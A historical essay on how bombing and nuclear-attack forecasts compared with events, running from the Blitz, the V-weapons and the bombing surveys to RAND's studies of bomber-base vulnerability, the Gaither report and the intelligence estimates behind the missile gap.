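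The bombers attacked London on every night but one for about eleven weeks. In one school in Stepney, two or three hundred homeless people shared ten pails and coal scuttles as lavatories. Some local officials lost their composure for a while. In West Ham, they demanded transport to evacuate the whole borough, or at least Silvertown, a district hemmed in by docks and rivers. The government sent the transport, but only about 2,900 people left Silvertown in it. Titmuss found anger and exhaustion in the records but no signs of panic. The suicide rate among women in England and Wales was about a fifth lower in 1941 than before the war.

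Many doctors noticed a lack of psychiatric patients, and *Work for Air Raid Victims*, a 1941 article, reported that raids had produced no appreciable number of cases. Tom Harrisson, a founder of the social research organisation Mass-Observation, thought doctors were missing an epidemic because people were ashamed to admit distress, according to Bodmin Keep, a museum in Cornwall. Some later historians have sympathised with him. Croft (2016), a doctoral thesis, finds that doctors never agreed on how much neurosis there was among civilians, and that official policy helped create the story that there was little. *Civilian Morale During the Second World War* (Durodie, Jones and colleagues, 2004) finds little evidence that admissions for mental illness rose appreciably, but leaves open whether more people developed physical complaints brought on by stress, such as indigestion without an ulcer.

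The planners had predicted that millions of people would be unable to function and that the government would be forced to make peace. Nothing like that happened. Harrisson may well have been right that the records leave out a good deal of suffering, but nobody could have hidden a collapse on that scale. Titmuss fairly cautions that the heavy raids came a year into the war and were lighter than expected. If 10,000 people had died on each of the first sixty days, as the forecast implied, the country might have behaved differently.

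### The bombers that got through

Radar helped the RAF win the daylight battle in the summer of 1940, but it does not explain why Britain survived the following winter, when nearly all the night bombers got through. Sholto Douglas, who had arranged the Biggin Hill trials, took over Fighter Command in November 1940. His *Air Operations by Fighter Command* (1948) records that the defenders had claimed 79 night bombers in the previous two months, about 0.5% of German sorties. A force losing aircraft at that rate would still have 86% of its strength after thirty raids.

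On the night of 14 November 1940 the Germans bombed Coventry for more than nine hours and killed several hundred people. British fighters flew 123 sorties without a confirmed success, and anti-aircraft gunners claimed to have shot down two bombers. Titmuss puts the German force at 330 and Douglas at nearly 500, so the loss rate was under 1% on either count.

Pilots had difficulty covering the last few miles to a bomber because they could no longer do it by eye. Some fighters carried small radar sets, but these had a range of 3½ miles at best, and less at low altitude. The Observer Corps could not fix a bomber's position precisely enough to bring a fighter within that range.

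Radar sets that let a controller follow both the fighter and the bomber over land began to arrive early in 1941. Until then the RAF had to improvise. It sent twenty of its own bombers to hunt over Birmingham, where the crews saw many German aircraft but could not manoeuvre well enough to attack them. One night in January it released 1,252 balloons carrying explosive charges, and some sixty German bombers flew through them, apparently unharmed. Interfering with the radio beams that guided the Germans to their targets worked much better. Douglas thought that until March 1941 this did as much as any other defence.

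On 10 May the defenders claimed 28 aircraft out of more than 500 sorties, or about 5%, a loss rate that would destroy nearly four-fifths of a force over thirty raids. But intensive bombing ended the next night, because Germany was moving its bombers east to attack the Soviet Union. Douglas was confident that he would soon have made the raids impossible had they continued, though he conceded that losses so far had been too low to stop them. So Baldwin had been right that bombers would get through, at least at night. For most of the Blitz the Germans bombed almost unopposed, and they failed because they had too few bombers and each one did too little damage.

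### Finding the target

Early in the war, some of the RAF's daylight raids over Germany lost as much as half the force, so it switched to bombing at night, when German defenders seldom found its bombers. But the bombers also seldom found their targets in the dark. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* describes how David Bensusan Butt, a British civil servant, used photographs to check the results of raids in June and July 1941. Of the aircraft whose crews reported attacking their target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. Over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, only one in ten had. These figures exclude the many aircraft that never attacked anything.

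Five miles is a generous margin. A circle with that radius covers about 79 square miles, so if bombs fell evenly across it, one in 500 would hit a 100-acre factory. Over the Ruhr, where nine crews in ten were outside the circle, one in 5,000 would hit. Bombs probably fell more densely near the middle, but even if that improved the odds tenfold, only one in 500 would hit the factory.

The RAF improved its navigation and also began to aim at whole cities, hoping to make industrial workers homeless and wear down their morale. In a wartime report on British public opinion, which appears in MOI Digital's *A History of the Ministry of Information, 1939-46*, people who had heard an air marshal's speech asked why bombing should "break German morale when it stiffened ours".

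Accuracy improved slowly. A radio aid called Gee could locate an aircraft only to within a diamond-shaped area three to four miles long, according to the official air force history published by the Government of Canada. When 69 aircraft set out to bomb Cologne using Gee alone, some of their bombs fell ten miles away. In a raid on Berlin that the Government of Canada describes, only five of 468 plotted photographs were within three miles of the aiming point, yet the bombs destroyed thirteen industrial works and 2,115 houses. Berlin was so large that bombers could miss by miles and still do considerable damage.

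### Schweinfurt, Nuremberg and the escort fighter

American commanders preferred to bomb by day so that their crews could see the target. They expected heavily armed B-17 bombers to defend themselves by flying in tight formation. On 14 October 1943 they sent 291 B-17s to bomb the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, far beyond the range of their escort fighters. German fighters attacked in strength once the escorts had turned back, and the Americans lost 60 bombers, or about 21%. At that rate a force shrinks to a tenth of its size in ten raids. Most of the bombers got through and bombed Schweinfurt, but the Americans could not sustain such losses and suspended deep raids without escorts.

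By then darkness no longer protected British bombers. German night fighters carried radar too, and on the night of 30 March 1944 they and anti-aircraft guns destroyed 95 of the 795 bombers the RAF sent to Nuremberg. The loss, 12% of the force, was Bomber Command's worst of the war, and most of the bombs missed the city.

Long-range fighters changed the daylight war. By March 1944, the American P-51 Mustang could fly to Berlin and back using extra fuel tanks that the pilot could drop before a fight. Trenchard had expected bombing alone to bring air superiority. As he had predicted, the Germans pulled fighters back to defend their cities, but those fighters nearly defeated the bombers at Schweinfurt. The Americans won air superiority when their own fighters could accompany the bombers, which served partly as bait, and shoot down the defenders. Germany lost trained pilots faster than it could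 replace them.

### The flying bomb and the rocket

Germany had few bombers left to send to London by 1944 and turned to missiles. The V-1 flying bomb flew straight and level at about six miles a minute. On the first full day of the attack, in mid-June, the Germans launched more than 200, of which 73 reached Greater London, according to the despatch by Air Marshal Roderic Hill in The Gazette. The defenders brought down 33, but 11 of those fell on built-up London.

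Hill had put his guns on the hills south of the city, where they and the fighters got in each other's way. In mid-July he moved all of them to the coast, with 23,000 men and women, without asking the Air Ministry, which told him it would hold him personally responsible for the result. In the first week the defenders did worse than in the week before, because the fighters had lost room to work. Then the gunners improved fast, with the help of better radar and shells that burst on nearing a target. *The Flying-Bomb Offensive*, an appendix to the official history of home defence, has the full count:

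| Period | Launched | Seen by the defenders | Destroyed | Share of those seen | Reached London |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 15 July 1944 | 4,361 | 2,934 | 1,241 | 42% | 1,270 |
| 16 July to 5 September 1944 | 4,656 | 3,791 | 2,222 | 59% | 1,070 |
| 16 September 1944 to 14 January 1945 | 1,200 | 638 | 403 | 63% | 66 |
| 3 to 29 March 1945 | 275 | 125 | 91 | 73% | 13 |

Guns destroyed 261 V-1s in the first period and almost 1,200 in the second. Hill counts 90 of 97 brought down on the best day, 28 August, slightly fewer than the press reported at the time. The results in the last two rows were only partly due to the defenders. Allied armies had captured the launching sites in France, so the Germans had to release most of their later V-1s from aircraft over the North Sea.

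Nobody ever shot down a V-2, a rocket that carried a warhead of about a ton, reached England from Holland in less than five minutes and fell faster than sound. General Frederick Pile, who commanded the anti-aircraft guns, wanted to fire a curtain of shells into its path. According to Hill in The Gazette, a panel of scientists calculated in March 1945 that 400 rounds would have at best one chance in thirty of hitting a rocket, or about 12,000 rounds for each hit. The Chiefs of Staff refused to let Pile test the idea.

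Allied aircraft could do little about the launching sites either, because a rocket needed only a small, hard platform, and the Germans fired from parks and woods in and around The Hague. According to *The Long-Range Rocket*, the supply of rockets and fuel seems to have limited the rate of fire more than the number of launching units did. The Germans had lost their planned depots in France, and Allied bombing of the railways made it hard to set up new ones. From January 1945 the British warned London's underground railway of approaching rockets so that it could close its floodgates, and only three rockets fell on the city without such a warning. They never extended the warnings to the public, partly because so many of the rockets they detected failed to reach London.

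Of the 1,115 V-2 rockets that fell in Britain or within sight of its shore, 518 hit the London region, where they killed 2,511 people, or nearly five per rocket. At the height of the attack, about ten rockets arrived each day, carrying roughly ten tons of explosive in total, while the 1937 forecast implied 600 tons of bombs a day. The defenders could not intercept any of the rockets, but London survived because there were few of them and none did more harm than a large bomb.

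The V-weapons diverted some Allied effort. From August 1943, Allied air forces aimed about 8% of the bombs they dropped in the western theatre at V-weapon targets. Germany probably lost more than the Allies did. Its armaments minister, Albert Speer, thought the factories should have built 3,000 fighters instead of the V-1s, although Hill points out in The Gazette that Germany lacked the pilots and fuel to use several thousand more fighters.

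### The bombing surveys

American and British teams followed the armies into Germany to find out what their bombing had achieved. The Allies had dropped roughly 1.35 million tons of bombs on Germany itself, about nineteen times what fell on Britain. At the old figure of 50 casualties per ton, those bombs would have killed or injured 67 million people, most of the population. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that bombing killed about 300,000 German civilians and wounded 780,000. Later estimates of the dead are higher, but still far below what the old figure implied.

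The survey's summary report called Allied air power decisive in western Europe, but it also found that German arms production had roughly tripled between early 1942 and mid-1944 despite the raids. The attacks on ball bearings had no measurable effect on essential war production. German civilians lost faith in victory but mostly went on working. Attacks on fuel and transport did far more damage. Output of aviation fuel from Germany's synthetic oil plants fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 tons in September. A separate British survey gave most of the credit to attacks on transport and much less to the bombing of cities. Looking back at the fears of the 1930s, the Americans concluded that the world "greatly over-estimated Germany's (air) strength", a line Titmuss quotes in *Arithmetic of Stress*.

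People have argued over these findings ever since. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who directed the American survey's work on the German economy, took the rise in production as evidence that bombing cities had largely failed. Defenders of the campaign reply that production would have risen further without it. The historian Adam Tooze argues that the raids on the Ruhr in 1943 halted the growth of German arms output for months. Germany also certainly kept guns and fighters at home that its armies needed elsewhere. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe how much an unbombed Germany would have produced. The survey's word "decisive" was also useful to American airmen, who wanted an air force independent of the army, like the one the British had created a generation earlier.

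Neither side's case supports the idea of a knock-out blow. Bombing helped defeat Germany over several years, alongside armies that had to occupy most of the country. The bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 came closest to a knock-out blow in Europe. The Dutch army surrendered within hours, but German troops were already deep inside the Netherlands.

### Tokyo and Hiroshima

In at least one city, bombing was deadlier than the Air Staff had predicted. On the night of 9 March 1945, American bombers dropped about 1,700 tons of bombs on Tokyo, almost all incendiaries, and the fires killed more than 80,000 people by the American survey's count. That is about fifty deaths per ton, three times what the Air Staff's rule implied. Tokyo had crowded wooden houses and weak air defences, and the wind was strong that night. Japan fought on for another five months after the raid.

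On 6 August a single B-29 destroyed most of Hiroshima with one atomic bomb. The survey put the dead at 70,000 to 80,000, more than 25 times as many as all the V-2s killed in Britain. It estimated that 220 B-29s with ordinary bombs could have done the same damage. That is well below the 500 sorties that Brodie and colleagues suggested, but it was still an enormous increase in the harm one bomber could do. A second bomb fell on Nagasaki three days later, just after the Soviet Union declared war on Japan, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. Historians still disagree about how much the bombs contributed to the surrender. The survey judged that Japan would have surrendered before the end of the year without them.

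The Hiroshima bomb weighed more than four tons, about four times what a V-2 could carry, so for the time being an atomic attack would have to come by aeroplane. Defenders had learned to shoot down aeroplanes in large numbers, though never all of them.

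## Why a surprise nuclear attack was thought decisive, 1945 to 1957

Nobody could intercept the V-2, but it was inaccurate and its warhead was small. Hydrogen bombs made both weaknesses matter much less. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. In 1952 the United States exploded a hydrogen device about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and in 1955 a Soviet aircraft dropped a hydrogen bomb of more than a megaton (a million tons of TNT).

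The distance at which a bomb does a given amount of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of its power. A one-megaton bomb is nearly 70 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, so it wrecks buildings about four times as far away, over some sixteen times the area. A missile carrying one could miss by miles and still destroy much of a city. In *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force, cited an intelligence estimate that by 1960 the Soviets would have a one-megaton bomb weighing only 3,000 pounds, which an ICBM could carry.

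The old belief that attackers would get through now had much better grounds than Baldwin's argument about cubic miles of airspace. The analysts who developed it most carefully feared, more than the loss of cities, that a surprise attack would destroy America's bombers on the ground and leave the country unable to hit back.

### Where to keep the bombers

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND for advice on bases for the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which would carry out any nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. SAC's main bomber, the B-47, could only reach targets about 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. SAC therefore planned to move most of its force from 30 bases in the United States to about 70 overseas when war began.

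*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared this plan with the alternatives. Bases near the Soviet Union saved fuel and tankers, but Soviet bombers could reach them easily and with little warning. Wohlstetter's team calculated that 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85% of the medium bombers in the United States in a surprise attack, but under 20% if the crews had enough warning to fly their aircraft away. Crews at overseas bases would seldom have time to do so.

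The team recommended keeping the bombers in America and using foreign bases only to refuel them, so that each aircraft would spend little time there. Refuelling all the bombers in the air would have been safer still, but would have made a bombing campaign more than three times as expensive. The Air Force was already moving in this direction and brought many of its bombers home.

This addressed the danger from bombers better than the danger from missiles. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, expected at most three minutes' warning of a missile attack, which "would barely permit even prayer". They estimated that about 150 missiles could destroy more than 80% of SAC's bombers.

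### The argument

Wohlstetter brought these ideas to the public in an article in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959. Together with the RAND studies, it makes roughly this argument:

1. An enemy who is considering a surprise attack will ask how much retaliation would follow it.
2. Only the weapons that survive the attack can retaliate.
3. American bombers stand in the open on a few dozen bases, and one bomb can destroy all the aircraft on a base.
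4. The Soviet Union will soon be able to hit those bases with too little warning for most of the bombers to escape.
5. A surprise attack could therefore leave America with too little force to deter it.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, and they undercut the common practice of comparing the two sides by number of bombers. A country with 2,000 exposed bombers may deter an attack less well than one with 200 protected ones. RAND called matching the Russians plane for plane "irrelevant to the problem of deterrence" in the strict sense. Soviet bombers were exposed too, but this did not help, because each side would then have a reason to strike first. Wohlstetter and Hoffman thought this would make both "trigger happy".

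Anyone with a list of bases could check the third step. The fourth was a forecast, though RAND argued that bombers alone could already make a surprise attack decisive. RAND modeled one attack for 1956 in which 148 Soviet bombers fly in low at night through gaps in the radar cover and 102 bombs explode over their targets. Strategic Air Command loses 95% of its aircraft in the United States. RAND allowed for breakdowns and navigation errors, but it also assumed that Soviet planners knew American weaknesses thoroughly and could assemble the force unnoticed.

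Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, defended such assumptions by criticizing the opposite ones. Many Western writers expected the Soviets to launch a mass attack straight over the Arctic, through the main radar line, perhaps after days of visible preparation. He called such plans "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies". The journalist Joseph Alsop had argued that an attacker would have to hit 400 SAC bases in the NATO countries alone, a figure Wohlstetter considered more than ten times too high.

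The fifth step depends on how much retaliation is enough to deter an attack. Another journalist, Richard Rovere, had written that ten American hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter a Russia with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even a well-sheltered bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving its share of such an attack. A surviving bomber would still need an order to go, enough fuel to reach Soviet territory, a way past the fighters and missiles there, and a target that shelters or evacuation had not protected.

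Suppose a third of a force of 1,600 bombers survives, and at each of those four hurdles 70% of the remaining bombers get through. About 130 bombers then destroy their targets. If only 5% of the force survives, about 19 do. Nineteen hydrogen bombs would be a catastrophe for any country, and many people thought that the prospect would restrain any sane government. Wohlstetter pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing more than 20 million people in the Second World War. He thought that its leaders might accept a smaller loss if they feared an American attack or a revolt spreading from Eastern Europe. He was right that deterrence depends on how the attacker sees the alternatives, but he had little evidence about how Soviet leaders would choose.

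### How many missiles?

A simple formula shows what the forecast for missiles depended on. Let r be the share of missiles that work and L the distance at which a warhead disables parked bombers. Let E be the missile's typical error, defined so that half the missiles land within that distance of the target. The chance that one missile knocks out the base it is aimed at is

p = r × (1 − 0.5^((L ÷ E)²))

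If the warhead's lethal radius L equals the missile's error E, a working missile has an even chance of disabling the bombers at its target. RAND expected an early Soviet missile to have an error of about 5 nautical miles and a one-megaton warhead that would disable bombers within about 4½ nautical miles. Those figures give a working missile a 43% chance. If half the missiles work, the chance p that any one missile succeeds is about 21%.

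If the attacker fires n missiles at a base, the chance that the base survives is (1 − p)ⁿ. SAC planned to have 55 bases in the United States by 1962. The table assumes that the attacker spreads its missiles as evenly as possible among these bases and that no bombers escape.

| Soviet missiles fired | Bases left out of 55, with an error of 5 nautical miles | Bases left out of 55, with an error of 2 nautical miles |
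|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53 | 50 |
| 25 | 50 | 43 |
| 100 | 36 | 17 |
| 250 | 18 | 3 |
| 500 | 6 | 0 |

To destroy nine bases in ten, the Soviets would need about 520 of the less accurate missiles or 190 of the more accurate ones. RAND calculated in detail that 250 of the less accurate missiles would damage about 70% of SAC's bombers and tankers, close to the two-thirds in the table. RAND was more pessimistic about better missiles and thought that fewer than 100 could destroy almost the whole force. The formula gives that result only if nearly all of them work.

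Accuracy matters a great deal once the attacker has a hundred missiles or more, but with ten, even the more accurate missile leaves 50 bases intact. The first two rows cover the range of Soviet launchers that American intelligence estimated in September 1961, and a missile attack of that size would have left SAC largely intact. The danger could therefore be mortal or minor, depending on how many missiles the Soviets had, which nobody in the West knew.

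### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It weighed 184 pounds. A second satellite, launched a month later, weighed about 1,120 pounds and carried a dog. Both went up on versions of the ICBM that the Soviets had tested that August.

The satellites proved that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket. A satellite needs slightly more speed than a warhead flying between continents, so a rocket that can put half a ton into orbit can send at least that much to the United States. After October, nobody could reasonably dismiss the August test as a boast.

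Sputnik did not show that the Soviets could build a warhead that would survive the heat of falling back through the atmosphere, because a satellite does not have to. The dummy warhead in the August test had broken up on the way down. Sputnik was also poor evidence that the Soviets could hit an airfield, because a satellite can miss its intended orbit by several miles and still be in orbit. Two successful launches showed nothing about how many missiles Soviet factories were making, or how quickly crews could fire them. The rocket used liquid oxygen, which boils away, so it could not stand fuelled and ready for long.

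RAND had assumed for years that the Soviets would build an ICBM, so Sputnik did little to change its argument, but it had a much larger effect on politics. The State Department's *Record of Legislative Leadership Meeting* describes a January 1958 discussion between Eisenhower and Republican leaders in which Senator William Knowland wanted an American satellite in orbit soon to keep budget demands from "going hog wild". Wohlstetter thought much of the American response missed the point. The government promised more bombers and rockets, and decided to station medium-range missiles in Europe. These missiles would stand in fixed positions close to the Soviet Union, much like the overseas bombers the Air Force had just brought home.

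### The Gaither report

A month after Sputnik, a panel of outside experts gave Eisenhower a secret report called *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*. The government had set up the panel that spring while considering whether to build fallout shelters for the whole country. It asked the panel to compare ways of protecting civilians from nuclear attack, including air defences and shelters, and to consider the deterrent value of America's forces.

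H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who also chaired RAND's board, was the first chairman. He fell ill in September, and the industrialists Robert Sprague and William Foster took over, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. More than ninety people took part, including the engineer Jerome Wiesner. Paul Nitze, a former State Department official who had helped write an earlier call for rearmament, did much of the drafting.

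The Security Resources Panel (1957), as the group was formally called, drew on existing studies instead of doing new research, so its agreement with RAND was not independent confirmation. It estimated that the Soviet economy was just over a third the size of America's but growing one and a half times as fast, and that the two countries were spending about the same on arms and heavy industry combined. If Soviet military spending kept rising as it had and American spending stayed flat, the Soviets might be spending twice as much within a decade. The panel also thought the Soviets had enough material for at least 1,500 nuclear weapons and had "probably surpassed us" in developing ICBMs.

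The panel's most alarming forecast was that by 1959 the Soviets might be able to launch an ICBM attack against which SAC, under existing plans, would be "almost completely vulnerable". RAND had been working with a date of 1960 or 1961. The panel called the next two years critical, but it also complained of "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities and how they were changing, and urged the government to collect better intelligence even at some risk.

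Two of the panel's inferences deserve suspicion. It had found no evidence "to refute the conclusion" that Soviet intentions were expansionist, which put the burden of proof on anyone who doubted that conclusion. It also noted that the Soviets had recently built few long-range bombers, and suggested that they were shifting their effort to missiles. That guess was sensible, but it treated a reassuring count of bombers as a sign of a growing missile threat, when analysts had no comparable count of missiles.

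The proposals came in two groups:

| Priority | Main proposals | Cost, 1959 to 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Keep bombers ready to leave within 7 to 22 minutes, disperse and shelter them, improve warning, raise the first force of ICBMs from 80 to 600 and of medium-range missiles from 60 to 240, speed up missile submarines | $19 billion |
| Somewhat lower | Build fallout shelters across the country, strengthen air defence, develop a defence against missiles | $25 billion |

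In its most expensive year, the whole programme would have added nearly $12 billion to a defence budget of $38 billion. The panel took the first few measures in the table almost directly from the vulnerability argument. But it wanted the 600 ICBMs partly "to match Russia's expected early ICBM capability", which was the kind of reasoning RAND had warned against. Unless the extra missiles were well protected, they would mostly give the Soviets more targets rather than help America retaliate.

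When the National Security Council discussed the report on 7 November, Eisenhower remarked that it would be interesting to see how long the matter stayed secret. It stayed secret for about six weeks, until *The Washington Post* published an account by Chalmers Roberts on 20 December. The account described a country in grave danger and included most of the recommendations. Eisenhower refused to release the report. Officials worried most about its timetable of American and Soviet strength, which they thought would alarm allies. The public therefore learned the panel's conclusions but could not examine its evidence or read its admission that the evidence was thin. The government declassified the report only in 1973, and Congress printed it three years later.

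### Eisenhower's doubts

Gaither had already briefed the president on 4 November. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), he said an attack could knock out America's bombers on the ground "today". Eisenhower replied that the forces were probably stronger than the panel suggested. He expected aircraft to remain the main means of attack for another five years, and thought America could strike the heavier blow throughout that time. He thought the truly critical period would come at the end of those five years.

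He also argued that overseas bases dispersed the force and let the West threaten the Soviet Union from many directions. This was his weakest reason, because RAND had been explaining for three years that those bases were the easiest to destroy. Wohlstetter later added that spreading bases across several countries barely complicated a missile attack, since the attacker could use each missile's flight time to schedule the launches so that all the missiles arrived together.

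Eisenhower's forecast about aircraft was much better. He expected missiles to play a minor part until about 1962, which implied that the Soviets would not have hundreds of them in 1959. He also had photographs from secret flights over the Soviet Union, which most of the panel had not seen.

Much of Eisenhower's resistance was about money and politics. Americans would carry a heavy load for a couple of years, he said, but the contest might last for decades, and he did not want "government by crisis". The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records that he asked whether the programme would require economic controls. John McCloy, a banker who had advised the panel, doubted that protecting SAC and improving air defence would need them, so the objection applied mainly to shelters. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state,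 feared that a huge American shelter programme would lose the country its European allies, who could not afford one. He also observed that the Soviets had made their greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when America was at its most powerful.

After the meeting, Sprague told Eisenhower and a few others privately how few SAC aircraft could have taken off in time on a recent day when the force was not on alert. According to the record, which gives no exact figure, the number was "relatively small" and SAC had since improved. Eisenhower thanked him and ended the private discussion. But he had already agreed that SAC needed to disperse its aircraft and protect its fuel and weapons, and had complained that dispersal was slow.

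### Remedies and numbers

The concern about bases was justified by where the aircraft were parked and how long crews took to get them into the air, and Sprague's visit to SAC's headquarters confirmed it. The United States could also fix the problem. RAND forecast that in a surprise attack by 300 bombers in 1961, almost every aircraft that could take off within 15 minutes would survive.

Spreading bombers over more bases helped up to a point, because the attacker had to send more weapons, which made the attack easier to detect. But Wohlstetter calculated that a squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers might cost half a billion dollars over five years, against $16 million for a missile that might destroy it. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he thought the cost ratio would favor the attacker by about ten to one.

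Concrete shelters gave the defender better value. Wohlstetter and Hoffman put the lethal radius of a half-megaton warhead against an aircraft in the open at nearly three nautical miles. That was about equal to the missile's error, so each working missile had an even chance of destroying the aircraft. An underground shelter costing some $567,000 cut the radius to about 3,600 feet, which by the formula above lowers the chance to about 3%. They estimated that 300 working missiles would destroy 30% of a force of medium bombers in such shelters. The shelters would give less protection against bombers, which could drop larger bombs more accurately, or against more accurate later missiles.

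An attacker would not know where submarines were, so their survival did not depend on whether concrete shelters could withstand more accurate weapons. Wohlstetter thought highly of submarines but warned that their crews might never receive the order to fire if an attack destroyed the communications centres. He wanted a mixture of forces, since an enemy would look for the weakness in any single one.

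RAND estimated that its fifty measures for protecting the bombers would cost about 5% of planned spending on SAC and its defence, with less than $60 million needed immediately. Most of the measures were worth buying even if the Soviets had no ICBMs, because Soviet bombers alone threatened the bases. But the argument was easy to exaggerate. When Air & Space Forces Magazine reprinted Wohlstetter's article, an editor concluded in a note that deterrent strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal", although Wohlstetter had asked how much would survive an attack, not how much to buy. The case for hundreds of extra American missiles, and for treating 1959 as a deadline, depended far more on how many missiles the Soviets would soon have.

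## How the missile gap was estimated and disproved, 1955 to 1961

Nobody in the West could count Soviet missiles in 1957. Two years earlier, Western analysts had badly miscounted the Soviet Union's long-range bombers, which were much easier to see.

### The bomber gap

In July 1955 the Soviet air force showed foreign guests its new jet bomber, which NATO called the Bison, at an air display near Moscow. By the usual account, ten Bisons flew past the stand, turned around out of sight and came back with eight more, so the guests counted 28 aircraft instead of 18. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear policy, has a different version, in which the same ten bombers passed six times.

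Western analysts inferred the factories' production rate from the display and projected that the Soviet Union would have 800 bombers by 1960. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), an estimate by American agencies printed by the State Department, projected in February 1960 that the Soviet force would have 135 heavy bombers that summer. The trick accounts for less than half of the error, because if the guests had counted 18 aircraft, the same extrapolation would still have produced about 510 bombers, nearly four times too many. The rest came from assuming that the Soviet Union would build bombers quickly because it could.

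Eisenhower doubted the bomber gap but could not disprove it until he had the U-2, a spy plane that cruised at about 70,000 feet, out of reach of Soviet fighters. In July 1956, U-2 pilots photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases. The US Air Force believed that the Soviets had almost 100 Bison bombers, but there were none at these bases. Because of those pictures, the White House turned down the Air Force's requests for extra B-52 bombers.

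Officials could not tell Congress about the pictures. When the CIA produced lower figures for Bison output that November without saying where they came from, some members suspected that either someone had inflated the old figures to win money for the Air Force or the White House had cut the new ones to save money.

The correction also contributed to the next scare. The Soviets had developed a heavy bomber but built few of them. Analysts, like the Gaither panel, assumed that the money was going into missiles instead, though the small number of bombers could also have meant that the Soviets were not determined to have a large intercontinental force. In the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, Howard Stoertz, a CIA official who reviewed the affair in 1968, lists this assumption among the influences on the estimators. The analysts were right that the Soviets preferred missiles, but most of the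 missiles they deployed over the next few years could not reach America.

### From "could" to "would"

In December 1957, two months after Sputnik, the agencies estimated how soon the Soviets could have ICBMs ready to fire. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) sets two thresholds, ten missiles for a first capability and 500 for a substantial one, and calls both arbitrary. The estimators expected the first ten between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought the Soviets could have 100 about a year after the first ten, and 500 after two or at most three years.

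In August 1958 the agencies moved their date for the first ten ICBMs back to 1959 and their date for 500 to 1961 or 1962. In a footnote to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, they explained that the larger numbers were estimates of what Soviet industry could produce, not of "probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles". They had no direct evidence that the Soviets were preparing to produce or deploy ICBMs. In CIA (1958), a paper from that November, one official thought that troops might receive the first production missiles early in 1959 but conceded that there was "no hard evidence" either way.

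An estimate of what the Soviets could build was useful to a planner who wanted to know the worst that could happen. But it was easy to mistake for a forecast, and it could be made with almost no information about what they were doing. The agencies began to ask what the Soviets *would* build only in 1959, when the flight tests fell behind schedule. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, describes how a panel of missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft changed its mind. The Soviets had carried out ten ICBM tests by November 1958, and the panel expected 20 to 30 more by the following July. When it met again in late August, there had been only 15. It concluded that the programme was "deliberate", not a crash effort.

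In their next major estimate, of February 1960, the agencies therefore tried to predict how many missiles Soviet leaders would choose to deploy. They calculated that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers to cripple America's bomber bases and unprotected missile sites in mid-1961. After such an attack, bombers in the air, submarines at sea and a few protected missiles could still retaliate. The Soviets would have needed a crash programme to have that many missiles in time, and nobody had seen signs of one. The agencies concluded that Soviet leaders would settle for 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961, enough to deter America and to strike first if war seemed imminent.

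The estimators had reversed RAND's argument, using the number of missiles needed to destroy the bombers to guess how many the Soviets would want. That was reasonable as a rough ceiling, but it does not produce 140 or any other specific number. Parkinson and Potter trace the low end of the range to one factory's output and the high end to that of two, though nobody knew how many factories were making ICBMs.

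The Air Force's intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, disagreed with the majority about Soviet aims. He thought the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority" and that neither cost nor difficulty would stop them, so he expected them to have 640 launchers by mid-1963. Both Walsh and the majority were inferring weapons from intentions, which is half of the circular argument Kaufmann warns about. The majority only assumed milder intentions.

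By August 1960 the estimators no longer trusted the calculation. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* acknowledges that small changes in the assumptions made the results "too various" to rely on. The estimators outlined three hypothetical Soviet programmes, large, medium and small, and each agency picked the one it found most plausible. The Air Force chose the large programme, CIA director Allen Dulles the medium one, and the Army and Navy the small one.

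The table below compares the estimates with the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to have. The first two rows give capacity in missiles, and the later rows give expected launchers. The mid-1961 figures for August 1960 come from a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). A dash means the service gave no separate number.

| Date of estimate | Mid-1961: main figure | Air Force | Army and Navy | Mid-1963: main figure | Air Force | Army and Navy |
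|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 100 to 500 possible | – | – | at least 500 possible | – | – |
| August 1958 | 100 to 500 possible | – | – | at least 500 possible | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 | 185 | 140 | 350 to 450 | 640 | – |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | at least 120 | "a few" | 150 to 300 | 550 | 100 to 200 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 | about 50 | – | 75 to 125 | about 250 | – |
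| **Actually deployed** | **4** | | | **91** | | |

The February 1960 estimate was at least 35 times too high for mid-1961, but only four or five times too high for mid-1963. The Soviets did build a large ICBM force, but several years later than the agencies expected. The delay mattered because the argument about vulnerable bombers depended on the Soviets having hundreds of missiles before America had protected its own forces.

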